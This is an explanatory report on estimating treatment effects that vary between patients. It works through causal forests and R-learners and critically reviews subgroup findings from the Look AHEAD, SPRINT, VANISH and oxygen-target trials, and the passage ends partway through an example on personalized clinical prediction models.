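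The effects of −3 and +4 are probably exaggerated. The algorithm chose this split because the gap between them was wide, and with dozens of traits and many thresholds to choose from, some split will have a wide gap by luck. **Honest splitting** corrects for this by dividing each tree's data in two, using one part to choose the splits and the other to estimate the effects in the leaves. Suppose eight other people go down the same tree, and the effects among them are −1 and +1.5. An honest tree uses those figures as its estimates. The outcomes used to choose the split are not used to estimate the effects, so the luck that widened the gap does not carry over to the estimates. However, each estimate is based on fewer people.

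**Residualizing** removes variation that has nothing to do with the treatment's effect. Before growing the causal trees, the analyst fits two ordinary forests. One predicts each person's outcome from their traits while ignoring treatment, m(x) = E[Y | X = x]. The other predicts their chance of being treated, p(x) = E[W | X = x], where W is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest. For each person the analyst uses only trees that did not include that person's data. Subtracting the predictions leaves two residuals, Y − m(x) and W − p(x), and within a single leaf the estimated effect is

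Σ (Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ))(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ))².

In observational data, the treatment residual adjusts for the fact that some kinds of people get the treatment more often. In an evenly randomized trial, p(x) is 0.5 for everyone, so the treatment residual is +0.5 or −0.5, and most of the gain comes from the outcome residual. For the four people with HbA1c below 7%, the denominator is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If m is their mean score of 6.5, then A, B, C and D contribute −1.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −1.25, for a total of −3. If m also depends on age, and is 5.5 for the younger two and 7.5 for the older two, each person contributes −0.75. The estimate is still −3, but the standard error is smaller because the contributions are now equal.

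A single tree gives crude estimates that jump at every threshold. A forest therefore contains hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown on a random subsample, and combines them through **forest weights**. To estimate the effect for someone with traits x, the algorithm finds the leaf that x falls into in each tree and gives weight to the participants who share it:

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) Σ_b 1{i is in L_b(x)} / |L_b(x)|.

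Here B is the number of trees, L_b(x) is the leaf of tree b that contains x, and |L_b(x)| is the number of people in that leaf. If there were two trees, with leaves of 5 and 10 people, a participant in both leaves would get a weight of (1/5 + 1/10)/2 = 0.15, and one in the second leaf only would get 0.05. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, in *Generalized Random Forests*, present this as an adaptive way of choosing neighbours. Two people count as close if they are alike in the traits that change the effect, even if they differ in everything else. The final estimate is the leaf formula with these weights:

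τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ))(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ))².

Wager and Athey (2018) showed how to put a confidence interval around a causal forest's estimate of the treatment effect for people with a given set of traits. In large samples, estimates from honest trees grown on random subsamples are approximately normally distributed around the true effect. The analyst can calculate the standard error from how much the estimate varies between trees grown on different subsamples, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% guarantee applies to one set of traits chosen in advance, so it no longer holds if the analyst looks through the intervals of 5,000 participants and picks out the worst.

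### Benefit for 86% and harm for 14%

In 2017 Aaron Baum and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a causal forest analysis of the 4,901 Look AHEAD participants whose data are in a public repository. They split the participants at random into two halves. They fitted a forest to the first half using 84 baseline traits, as Healio's *Look AHEAD* (2017) reports. HbA1c and self-rated general health, as scored by the standard SF-36 questionnaire, best distinguished people with different treatment effects. They then tested the resulting groups in the second half with conventional survival models.

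| Group in the test half | People | Events with programme | Events without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c below 6.8% and health score below 48 | 350 | 27 of 171 (15.8%) | 15 of 179 (8.4%) | +7.4 (0.6 to 14.2) |
| Everyone else | 2,101 | 167 of 1,046 (16.0%) | 205 of 1,055 (19.4%) | −3.5 (−6.7 to −0.2) |

Testing on people whose data had not been used to build the forest is a safeguard that many subgroup analyses lack. But the evidence of harm consists of 27 events in the programme group against 15 in the comparison group. With two fewer events in the programme group, the confidence interval would have included zero.

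The abstract gives a P value of 0.003 for the harm, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The confidence interval of 0.60 to 14.22 implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the estimate of 7.41 has a P value of about 0.03. The printed value may be a typo, or it may belong to a different test. The two groups' effects differ by 10.9 points with a standard error of 3.9, so a test of interaction would give P ≈ 0.005, which is closer to the printed value.

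The supposedly harmed minority's control group also had an oddly low event rate. With the programme, the minority had events about as often as everyone else, 15.8% against 16.0%, and they look harmed because so few of their controls had events. According to Bancks and colleagues' counts, about 13% of people in the whole trial with an HbA1c of 6.8% or less had an event. At that rate, the minority's 179 controls would have had about 24 events, but they had 15, which is roughly two standard deviations lower. Chance may have produced part of the gap, because there is no obvious reason for people who rate their health as poor to have unusually healthy hearts. "Poor" is also a strong word here, since the cut-off of 48 is slightly above the trial's average score of 47.2.

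Harm to this minority explains at most part of the trial's neutral overall result, although Baum and colleagues concluded that it was the cause. In the half of the trial used to test the forest, including the minority changed the average effect from −3.5 points to −1.9, which is still a benefit. The whole trial's effect was closer to zero, at −0.5, because the programme looked slightly harmful in the half used to train the forest. In that half, 199 of 1,231 people in the programme and 186 of 1,219 controls had events, a difference of +0.9. The two halves differed in this way even though the trial was split at random.

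Mount Sinai announced in a press release that 85% of the study sample had a significant reduction in cardiovascular illness and death. Coonan, Schnell and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Bayesian credible subgroups method to identify populations benefiting from treatment*, objected that an average benefit across a large group doesn't mean that every kind of person in it benefits. They fitted a Bayesian model with four traits (age, sex, HbA1c and self-rated health) and looked for a set of trait combinations with at least an 80% probability that the treatment was beneficial for every combination in the set. Fewer than 0.5% of participants had a combination that met this standard, and fewer than 2% had one with evidence of no benefit or harm. The data were inconclusive for everyone else.

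This standard is much stricter than Baum's, so the small number is unsurprising. The paper is less useful on who benefits. According to its abstract, women with poorer glucose control and poor self-rated health benefited most, but the model's coefficients imply that people with better glucose control (lower HbA1c) and better self-rated health did.

### Reanalyses that point the other way

Bancks and colleagues used all 5,145 participants and tested only whether the effect varied with HbA1c. It did (P < 0.0001 for the interaction), but in the opposite direction to Baum's result. The hazard ratio was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) in the fifth of participants with the lowest HbA1c, up to 6.3%, and 0.80 (0.66 to 0.96) in the next fifth, up to 6.8%. In the highest fifth, 8.2% and above, it was 1.27 (1.02 to 1.58), which indicates harm. The estimated effect changed from benefit to harm at an HbA1c of 7.7%.

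The published interval for the highest fifth is narrower than its 204 events alone could produce. That many events cannot give a standard error below about 0.14 for the logarithm of the hazard ratio, but the interval implies 0.11. The logarithms of the three hazard ratios also lie almost exactly on a straight line. Both facts suggest a model in which the effect changes steadily with HbA1c, so that the estimate for each fifth also draws on data from the others. With only the highest fifth's own events, an estimate of 1.27 would have an interval of about 0.97 to 1.67. The evidence that the effect varies with HbA1c is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme harmed anyone.

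Even in the highest fifth, the programme group had fewer deaths than the controls, both from cardiovascular causes and overall, but more non-fatal heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for angina. Bancks and colleagues suggest that doctors, who knew which patients were in the programme, may have watched those with high HbA1c more closely and caught milder events earlier. Another possible reason is that the programme worked less well for these patients. At two years, 31% of programme participants in the highest fifth had lost 7% of their weight, compared with 46% in the lowest. That could explain a lack of benefit, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they had more strokes than the controls.

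An earlier paper from the same research group, *Type 2 Diabetes Subgroups, Risk for Complications, and Differential Effects* (2021), used a clustering algorithm to sort participants into four groups by age at diagnosis, body mass index, waist size and HbA1c. Only the group with poor glucose control, 14% of the sample, had more cardiovascular events with the programme than without it, with a hazard ratio of 1.85 (1.32 to 2.61).

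In *Heterogeneity of treatment effects from an intensive lifestyle weight loss intervention*, De Vries and colleagues fitted a penalized Cox regression, a survival model that shrinks weakly supported coefficients towards zero, to the 4,901 people in the public data. They then sorted these people into quarters by predicted effect. AJMC's *Study finds lifestyle intervention aimed at weight loss may reduce cardiovascular events* reports no effect in the middle two quarters and a hazard ratio of 1.37 (1.09 to 1.73) in the last. Because the researchers sorted the same people they had used to fit the model, some spread between the quarters would appear even if the programme affected everyone equally. Shrinking the coefficients reduces this problem but does not remove it.

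The results of other forest analyses differ from Baum's and from one another. In *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, Komura, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bayesian causal forest to events in the first seven years. Among people with no earlier cardiovascular disease and an HbA1c below 7%, the programme lowered risk by 3.2 points (0.8 to 5.7). The worst result was for people with a previous heart attack, whose risk was 9.8 points higher with the programme, but the interval ran from 21.0 points higher to 1.5 lower. A preprint, *Subgroup-Specific Cardiovascular Effects of Intensive Lifestyle Intervention*, picked out mental health, years since diagnosis and a urine test for kidney damage. For its best group, it reports a hazard ratio of 0.87 with an interval of 0.48 to 0.87, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. *Heterogeneous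 Treatment Effects of an Intensive Lifestyle Intervention*, a 2024 conference abstract by Davis, Huckfeldt and colleagues, also used causal forests and detected no variation in the programme's effects on cardiovascular outcomes. It did find that the effects on weight and HbA1c varied in the first year, but the people who responded well then were not the ones who responded well in the fourth.

| Analysis | Who benefited | Who did not |
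|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | HbA1c of 6.8% or more, or lower with good self-rated health | HbA1c below 6.8% with poor self-rated health: harm |
| Bancks and colleagues | HbA1c up to 6.8% | HbA1c of 8.2% or more: harm |
| Komura and colleagues | HbA1c below 7% and no earlier cardiovascular disease | Previous heart attack: possible harm |
| *Subgroup-Specific Cardiovascular Effects of Intensive Lifestyle Intervention* | Good mental health and signs of kidney damage | Everyone else: no benefit |
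| Davis and colleagues | No differences detected | No differences detected |

### Why one trial can yield opposite subgroups

Some of the conflict comes from the way the groups overlap. Baum's benefiting group includes everyone in Bancks's highest fifth, and it could benefit on average even if that fifth were harmed. Bancks's two lowest fifths also mix people who rate their health well with people who rate it badly. The programme could in principle help people with low HbA1c and good self-rated health while harming both people with low HbA1c and poor self-rated health and people in Bancks's highest fifth.

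However, the published estimates cannot all be right. Assume that the programme raised risk by about 4 percentage points in the highest fifth and had no effect in the middle two, roughly as Bancks found. For risk to fall by 3.5 points on average across Baum's whole benefiting group, it would then have to fall by about 14 points among the remaining members, who have low HbA1c and good self-rated health, but only 13% of people with low HbA1c had an event at all.

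Both sets of intervals are wide, so the true effects could be quite different from the estimates. Baum's estimate of harm has a standard error of 3.5 points, several times the size of the trial's overall effect. The choice of traits is also unstable, because Baum's forest was trained on one random half of the data, and with a different half, other traits could have ranked highest.

HbA1c may also be a proxy for another trait. In Bancks's lowest fifth, people had typically had diabetes for two or three years, and about 4% used insulin. In the highest fifth, the figures were seven years and 30%. When traits are this closely related, one method may select HbA1c and another the duration of diabetes, and neither may be the cause.

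More papers report a problem at high HbA1c than at low, but they are not independent evidence, because they all draw on the same participants and the same 800 or so events. If a few extra strokes occurred by chance among programme participants with high HbA1c, they will show up in every analysis that sorts people by HbA1c. The case for harm at high HbA1c is somewhat better than the case for harm in Baum's minority, because it uses the whole trial and a single trait, but Bancks and colleagues chose that trait after the trial and call their findings exploratory.

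### Checks on a forest's estimates

A causal forest always produces a range of estimated effects and a ranking of traits, even if the true effect is the same for everyone. Analysts therefore need to check whether the variation is real. Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Forests in Practice*, applied three checks to a trial in British Columbia that gave low-income adults coupons worth 21 Canadian dollars a week for farmers' markets. The outcome was a diet quality score from 0 to 100. Among the 263 people analysed, the average effect was −0.8 points (−3.9 to 2.3). The forest, which used 12 baseline traits and 11,000 trees, predicted effects above and below this average.

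The **best linear prediction test** compares predicted effects with actual outcomes through a regression:

Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) = α · τ̄ · (Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) + β · (τ̂(Xᵢ) − τ̄) · (Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) + error,

where τ̄ is the mean of the predicted effects, and each prediction comes from trees that did not use that person's data. If α is 1, the forest has the average effect right. If β is 1, it has the differences between people right, and if β is zero, the predicted differences are noise. In the food trial β was 0.44 with P = 0.27. Taken at face value, two people whose predicted effects differ by 5 points would really differ by about 2, but the data could not rule out no difference. The estimate of α was 0.95 and also not significant, which is unsurprising when the average effect itself is close to zero.

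In a second check, the analyst fits the forest to part of the data, groups the remaining people by predicted effect and compares the groups' actual effects. Aktary and colleagues trained on 70% of participants and split the other 30% at the median prediction. The actual effect was 2.3 points lower in the group with higher predictions, with an interval from 13.5 lower to 9.0 higher. Each group had only about 40 people, so the interval is too wide for the comparison to show much.

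The **rank-weighted average treatment effect** avoids a single cut-off. The analyst ranks people from the highest predicted effect to the lowest and, for every fraction q, calculates

TOC(q) = (average effect among the top fraction q) − (average effect among everyone).

The targeting operator characteristic (TOC) curve stays near zero if the ranking is useless, and starts high and falls to zero at q = 1 if the ranking is good. The area under the curve, which summarizes it in one number, was −1.0 in the food trial (P = 0.77).

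The direction of the ranking affects the area. In the report's opening example, 900 people gain 2 points and 100 lose 8. If the analyst ranks them perfectly from largest gain to largest loss, the curve stays at 1 until q = 0.9 and the area is 0.95. If the analyst ranks by harm instead, the top tenth lose 8 points while the average person gains 1, so the curve starts at 9 and the area is 2.3. The area gives the most weight to people at the top of the list, so an analyst looking for a small harmed group should put the people with the worst predicted effects first.

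The forest failed all three checks, but this doesn't show that the coupons affected everyone equally. Aktary and colleagues simulated trials with the same kinds of participants in which the effect differed by 5 points between people with more and less education, a difference they considered meaningful. With 263 people, the best linear prediction test detected this difference in 40% of the simulations, and it took about 1,050 people to reach 80%. The forest still ranked the traits in the real data, with body mass index first, so a high rank is not evidence that a trait changes the effect.

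### Smokers in SPRINT and potassium in VANISH

In *Assessment of Risk of Harm Associated With Intensive Blood Pressure Management* (Scarpa, Bruzelius and colleagues, 2019), Baum and several of his co-authors used a similar design on SPRINT, a trial that compared systolic blood pressure (the upper number) targets of below 120 and below 140 in 9,361 people. The lower target reduced cardiovascular events overall. The team grew 1,000 trees on half of the data and collected the 6% of leaves in which the lower target appeared harmful. They tested those groups on the other half, and the harm appeared again in one group, smokers with a starting systolic pressure above 144. Of these smokers, 12 of 110 had an event with the lower target and 6 of 126 with the higher.

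From those 18 events, Scarpa and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 10.6, with an interval from 1.3 to 86.1, although the simple ratio of the two rates is 2.3. Their survival model compared patients only with others at the same clinic, and SPRINT had 102 clinics, so the estimate must depend on the few clinics where an event occurred. They also reported that treatment would cause one event for every 44 such patients, but the raw rates imply one for every 16. They had some supporting evidence, since acute kidney injury was more common with the lower target in this group, 11 cases against 4, and there had been hints of the same problem in smokers in an older blood pressure trial. They still presented the result as a hypothesis that needed testing in other patients.

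Van Vogt and colleagues used a much smaller trial, VANISH, which compared two drugs for raising blood pressure, vasopressin and norepinephrine, in 408 patients with septic shock. The best linear prediction test gave β = 0.73 and P = 0.12, which is weak evidence that the effect varied. The trees most often split first on blood potassium, at an average of 4.68 millimoles per litre, which is within the normal range. Above that level, 28-day survival was 26 percentage points lower with vasopressin than with norepinephrine (interval 15 to 37). At or below it, survival was 7 points higher with vasopressin, but the interval included zero.

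A conventional interaction test also identified potassium, and the interaction remained significant after correction for 49 tests. But the 26-point estimate comes from the same patients whose data were used to set the threshold, and Van Vogt and colleagues warn that its interval is probably too narrow. The forest's result also depended on how they described the patients. When they replaced individual measurements, including potassium, with the summary scores doctors use for severity of illness, β became −7.7 and the forest no longer showed signs that the effect varied between patients.

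Van Vogt and colleagues tested their method for finding thresholds on 1,000 simulated trials, and the forest picked the right trait every time. But every simulated trial contained a real subgroup, so the test does not show how often the method would find one that isn't there. They advise against basing treatment on subgroups found this way until further research has confirmed them, for example by testing the predictions in a separate trial, as other researchers had already done for oxygen targets in intensive care.

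## Oxygen targets in intensive care: predicted harms tested in later trials

All the Look AHEAD analyses drew on one set of participants, so none could show whether its pattern would hold in other people. In intensive care, researchers used one trial to build a model that predicts how oxygen targets affect individual patients, then tested it on another trial. Patients predicted to be harmed by a lower target did die more often with it than with a higher one. Larger trials have since found no overall difference between lower and higher targets, but they did not test the model.

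### Why the trials came out neutral

Patients on a mechanical ventilator usually breathe air enriched with oxygen. Staff adjust the amount to keep oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, near a target. Too little oxygen damages organs, especially the brain, but too much may also damage tissue, so several trials have compared lower and higher targets. None of the trials withheld oxygen, so "harm" in this section means a worse outcome than with the other target.

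The PILOT trial, reported in *Oxygen-Saturation Targets for Critically Ill Adults Receiving Mechanical Ventilation*, compared SpO2 targets of 90%, 94% and 98% in 2,541 patients at one US hospital. ICU-ROX studied 965 patients in 21 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. The lower-oxygen group received the least oxygen that kept SpO2 above 90%, with an alarm at 96%, and the other group received usual care. Neither trial found a difference in deaths or in days alive without a ventilator.

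A neutral result could mean that the target doesn't matter within this range, that the groups received amounts of oxygen too similar to show a difference, or that a lower target helps some patients and harms others, and the effects cancel out as they did in COAG. According to UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*, the team that built the model suspected the third explanation. Earlier subgroup results had suggested it. Among ICU-ROX patients with suspected hypoxic brain injury (damage from lack of oxygen, usually after cardiac arrest), 43% died within 180 days with the lower target and 59% with usual care.

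### The R-learner

In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults* (2024), Buell, Spicer and colleagues used data from the 1,682 PILOT patients with oxygen targets of 90% or 98% to build a model that predicted how the lower target would change each patient's risk of dying within 28 days. The model used traits recorded before treatment began, including age, sex, diagnosis, heart rate, blood pressure, kidney function, ventilator settings and an overall risk score. The researchers compared six algorithms on PILOT data and chose an R-learner, a method that Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager developed.

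Like a causal forest, the R-learner works with residuals. Let Y be 1 if the patient dies and W be 1 if the patient has the lower target, with m(x) and p(x) defined as before. If b(x) is the risk of death with the higher target, then m(x) = b(x) + p(x)τ(x), and subtracting this from the outcome leaves

Y − m(X) = (W − p(X)) · τ(X) + noise.

The R-learner looks for the function τ that fits this equation best, by minimizing the loss

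L(τ) = (1/n) Σ [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) · τ(Xᵢ)]² + Λ(τ).

The first term in the square brackets is how much better or worse a patient did than expected from their traits. The second is how much of that difference the proposed effect accounts for, given the patient's target. Squaring penalizes large errors, and Λ(τ) penalizes complicated functions, which might otherwise fit noise. If τ is constant within a leaf and there is no penalty, the causal forest's leaf formula gives the τ that minimizes the expression.

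Suppose that half of patients get each target, and that patients of a certain kind have a 30% risk of death overall. Dividing the outcome residual by the treatment residual gives a very noisy estimate of each patient's effect:

| Target | Patient died | Patient survived |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.7 / 0.5 = +1.4 | −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6 |
| Higher | 0.7 / −0.5 = −1.4 | −0.3 / −0.5 = +0.6 |

No real effect on a risk can be as large as 1.4, but the noise averages out over many patients. If 40% die with the lower target and 20% with the higher one, the mean in the first row is 0.4 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.20. The mean in the second row is also 0.20, and both equal the true effect, a 20-percentage-point increase in the risk of death with the lower target.

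Any regression method that can minimize this loss can estimate τ. Buell and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. They averaged the predictions of five models because random choices during fitting slightly affect the results.

### The test in a second trial

The researchers then applied the PILOT model to the 965 ICU-ROX patients. Its predictions for individuals ranged from a 27.2-point fall in mortality with the lower target to a 34.4-point rise. They ranked the patients by predicted effect, divided them into thirds and compared deaths within each third:

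| Third of ICU-ROX patients | Deaths with lower target | Deaths with higher target | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to do better with lower | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Predicted to do about the same | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | +0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Predicted to do better with higher | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | +13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

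The differences follow the predicted order, and the interaction test gave P = 0.02. But only the last third shows a clear effect, so the results support the predicted harm from a lower target better than the predicted benefit.

This check is stronger than testing on a held-out half of the same trial, as Baum did with Look AHEAD. Two halves of one trial share hospitals, staff and treatment protocols, so a pattern peculiar to that setting can appear in both. PILOT and ICU-ROX took place in different countries and used different versions of the two targets. The check was not completely independent, though, because researchers had already published ICU-ROX results for brain injury and sepsis when Buell's team chose diagnosis as a predictor.

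The check also covers only averages over about 320 patients, so it can't confirm that any individual faced a 34-point increase in risk. When the researchers reversed the procedure, building the model on ICU-ROX and testing it on PILOT, it performed worse. They attributed this to having fewer patients to build it on.

### The qini curve and the C-for-benefit

Two further measures assess how well a model ranks patients. The **qini curve** comes from direct marketing, where companies want to know which customers an advertisement will influence. The analyst ranks patients from the greatest predicted benefit to the least, and for the first k patients calculates

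Q(k) = S₁(k) − S₀(k) · n₁(k) / n₀(k).

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with the lower and higher targets among those k, and S₁ and S₀ are the numbers who survived. The ratio n₁/n₀ corrects for any difference in group size. Q(k) is thus the number of extra survivors associated with the lower target. The thirds in ICU-ROX give three points on the curve:

| Patients included | Survivors, lower target | Survivors, higher target (rescaled) | Q | Q expected from a random ranking |
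|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 111 | 100.9 | +10.1 | −4.0 |
| First two thirds | 228 | 218.3 | +9.7 | −8.1 |
| Everyone | 332 | 344.1 | −12.1 | −12.1 |

A random ranking would produce a straight line from zero to the final value. The model's curve is well above that line, and the area between them summarizes the quality of the ranking. Buell and colleagues reported an adjusted area of 2.27, without a confidence interval. Any value above zero is better than chance.

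The qini curve's height above the random line is proportional to q · TOC(q), where q is the fraction of patients included and TOC is the targeting operator characteristic curve used to check causal forests. The qini curve therefore gives less weight to the top of the ranking than the TOC curve does, which makes it less suitable for finding a small group with a large effect.

To calculate the **C-for-benefit**, the analyst matches each patient on the lower target with one on the higher target who has a similar predicted benefit. A pair's observed benefit is +1 if only the patient on the lower target survived, −1 if only the other patient survived, and 0 if both had the same outcome. The analyst then compares each pair with every other pair that has a different observed benefit. The C-for-benefit is the proportion of these comparisons in which the pair with the greater observed benefit also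 had the greater predicted benefit.

Suppose three pairs have predicted benefits of 10, 2 and −8 points and observed benefits of 0, +1 and −1. The model wrongly ranks the first pair above the second but correctly ranks both above the third. Two of the three comparisons are right, so the C-for-benefit is 0.67. In ICU-ROX it was 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60, and guessing would score 0.50. Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because chance strongly affects which patient in a pair survives. Still, 0.55 is a modest result for a model meant for choosing individual patients' treatments.

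### How many deaths individual targets might prevent

Buell and colleagues estimated that mortality in ICU-ROX would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (1.9 to 10.9) if each patient had received the target the model recommended instead of the randomly assigned one. The figures for the thirds suggest a smaller gain. Giving the first third the lower target and everyone else the higher one would have reduced overall mortality from 30.2% to about 27.0%, or by about 3 points.

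The published figure matches the average difference across the three thirds, (6.1 + 0.2 + 13.0) / 3 = 6.4. That average compares the recommended target with the opposite one, but about half of the patients received the recommended target by chance. The gain over random assignment could reach 6.4 points only if the model also separated patients very well within the middle third, where it predicted the smallest differences.

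Doctors don't choose targets at random either. A simpler policy would be to give everyone the higher target, under which slightly fewer patients died in ICU-ROX. The model's recommendations differ from that policy only for the first third of patients, so the overall gain is a third of 6.1 points, or about 2 points. The interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.5. ICU-ROX therefore doesn't show that individual targets would save more lives than a higher target for everyone.

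### UK-ROX and LOGICAL

UK-ROX, by far the largest of the completed trials, randomized 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 intensive care units to an oxygen saturation target of 90% or to usual care. Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, reported that 35.4% of patients in the 90% target group died within 90 days, compared with 34.9% in the usual-care group. The adjusted difference was +0.7 percentage points (−0.7 to 2.0).

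The planned comparison of effects by diagnosis found no significant interaction. Critical Care Reviews' *Conservative Oxygen Therapy With Mechanical Ventilation in Critically Ill Adult Patients* reports that among 1,504 patients with hypoxic brain injury, mortality was 58.0% with the lower target and 58.6% with usual care. The adjusted difference was −1.3 points (−6.2 to 3.6), which is incompatible with a benefit as large as the 16 points seen in ICU-ROX. For the 5,443 patients with sepsis, Martin and colleagues noted that the direction of the result agreed with Buell's model, which had linked sepsis to better outcomes with a higher target. Only 363 patients had other acute brain injuries. With about a third of them dying, an estimate for that group would be uncertain by some 10 points either way.

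UK-ROX also compared much more similar treatments than PILOT did. Average SpO2 was 93.3% in the lower group and 95.1% in the usual-care group, while PILOT's targets were 90% and 98%. If oxygen harms some patients only at high levels, UK-ROX's usual-care group may have received too little for the harm to appear. Doctors could also exclude patients if they thought a lower target was clearly right or clearly wrong for them, which may have kept out some of the people with the largest effects.

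The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ) led LOGICAL, a trial published in June 2026 that directly tested the apparent benefit after cardiac arrest. It randomized 1,840 unresponsive, ventilated patients to conservative or liberal oxygen. The conservative group had an alarm at 95% SpO2, and staff reduced its oxygen towards the level in ordinary air. The liberal group had no upper limit and breathed at least 30% oxygen while on the ventilator. MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* reports that 38.2% of the conservative group and 39.7% of the liberal group had survived with good function after 180 days.

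The adjusted difference was −0.9 points (−5.5 to 3.7). Investigators had planned the trial to detect a gain of 8.5 points, based partly on the ICU-ROX subgroup, and the interval excludes a gain that large. The groups did receive different treatment. The Bottom Line's *LOGICAL*, a summary for intensive care doctors, reports that the median patient spent 21% of the time at an SpO2 of 97% or more in the conservative group, against 53% in the liberal group. Patients in the conservative group were also more likely to have at least one low blood oxygen reading (43.4% against 27.5%). Investigators found no difference in effect by the cause or place of the arrest, the heart's first recorded rhythm, or the time to randomization.

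### Why a null result in one diagnosis doesn't test the model

In ICU-ROX, patients with brain injuries were more common among those the model expected to benefit from a lower target. LOGICAL may therefore look like a refutation, but many patients with the same diagnosis had the opposite prediction:

| Diagnosis in ICU-ROX | Better with lower | About the same | Better with higher | Implied average effect in points |
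|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoxic brain injury | 84 | 46 | 36 | −0.2 |
| Other acute brain injury | 90 | 86 | 41 | 0.0 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 33 | 43 | +4.6 |

The last column assumes that patients in each third responded as that third did on average. For hypoxic brain injury, this gives (84 × −6.1 + 46 × 0.2 + 36 × 13.0) / 166 = −0.2. On this assumption, a trial in hypoxic brain injury should find almost no average effect, as LOGICAL did. The model's most important predictors were blood pressure, heart rate, age and carbon dioxide in the blood. Two patients with the same diagnosis can differ in all of these and receive opposite recommendations.

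By the same calculation, diagnosis subgroups in UK-ROX were a weak test. The implied effect in sepsis is only about 2 points worse than the average of 2.4 points across all ICU-ROX patients. UK-ROX could easily have missed a difference of that size, especially because oxygen levels in its two groups were so similar.

LOGICAL does give an indirect reason to trust the model less. Both trials behind the model, PILOT and ICU-ROX, showed an apparent benefit after cardiac arrest. Critical Care Reviews' *Conservative Oxygen for Unresponsive Patients after Cardiac Arrest* describes a PILOT analysis in which 22.6% of such patients survived with a good outcome with the lower or middle target, compared with 12.7% with the higher one. If both results were largely luck, the model may have learned a chance pattern from PILOT that happened to recur in ICU-ROX. If the 84 patients with hypoxic brain injury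 in the first third had the full 16-point benefit of the ICU-ROX subgroup, they would account for about 4 of that third's 6.1 points. This estimate is rough because the subgroup result covers 180 days and the model's test covers 28.

Other evidence on particular diagnoses conflicts. Physician's Weekly reported that among ICU-ROX patients with brain injuries not caused by lack of oxygen, 34.5% died within 180 days with the lower target and 26.9% with usual care. The interval included the possibility of no difference, but the direction is the opposite of what Buell's team suggested for these patients. For sepsis, *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, a meta-analysis, suggests that a lower target may help, whereas the model and UK-ROX both point towards a higher one.

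### What would test it directly

The easiest direct test would apply the model, without refitting it, to another randomized trial. Analysts would calculate each patient's predicted effect before seeing the outcomes, then check whether the actual effects followed the predictions. UK-ROX is large enough, and Martin and colleagues planned a machine-learning analysis of it. *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* (Skrifvars and Aneman, 2025) described that analysis as under way. However, fitting a new model to UK-ROX would not test the old one. Another problem is that many of the trial's physiological measurements cover the first 24 hours in intensive care, so some may date from after randomization, when the oxygen target could already have affected them.

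A new trial could instead randomize patients to the model's recommended target or a standard one. This would measure the benefit of using the model, but inefficiently, because most patients would get the same target in either group. If the standard were the higher target and the true gain were 2 points, the trial would need more than 20,000 patients for 90% power. It would need about 2,600 if it randomized only patients predicted to do better with a lower target and their true benefit were 6.1 points. Buell and colleagues called for a prospective trial and warned against treating their results as definitive guidance.

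Mega-ROX, the programme that included LOGICAL, could supply much of the missing evidence. It has reached 40,000 participants, according to MRINZ, and includes separate studies of sepsis and acute brain injury. Its investigators expected conservative oxygen to reduce deaths overall but, according to ANZICS's *Mega-ROX* page, also expected patients with sepsis or non-hypoxic brain injuries to respond differently. In *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, Martin and Grocott (2025) expect data from UK-ROX and Mega-ROX to improve models of how oxygen affects individual patients. As of December 2026, neither Mega-ROX's main results nor a test of Buell's model in a third trial appears to have been published.

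## Clinical prediction models that use group attributes

The oxygen model predicted how a treatment would change a patient's risk. Most clinical prediction models only estimate the risk itself, such as the chance that a patient has a disease or will die in intensive care. Developers often add group attributes like sex, age group or HIV status to these models, expecting this information to improve predictions for everyone. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) showed that adding these attributes can make predictions worse for some of the groups that supplied the information.

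Researchers trained two kinds of model on the same patients. A generic model ignores group attributes, and a personalized model uses them. In this section, a personalized model harms a group if it predicts less accurately for that group than the generic model does.

One model screens for sleep apnoea. Adding sex and three age bands reduced its error rate on the 1,152 training patients from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These increases amount to about three extra errors among 123 women and one among 49 men.

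### How adding attributes can hurt one group

An invented example from the same paper has 101 patients who differ only in sex and age:

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
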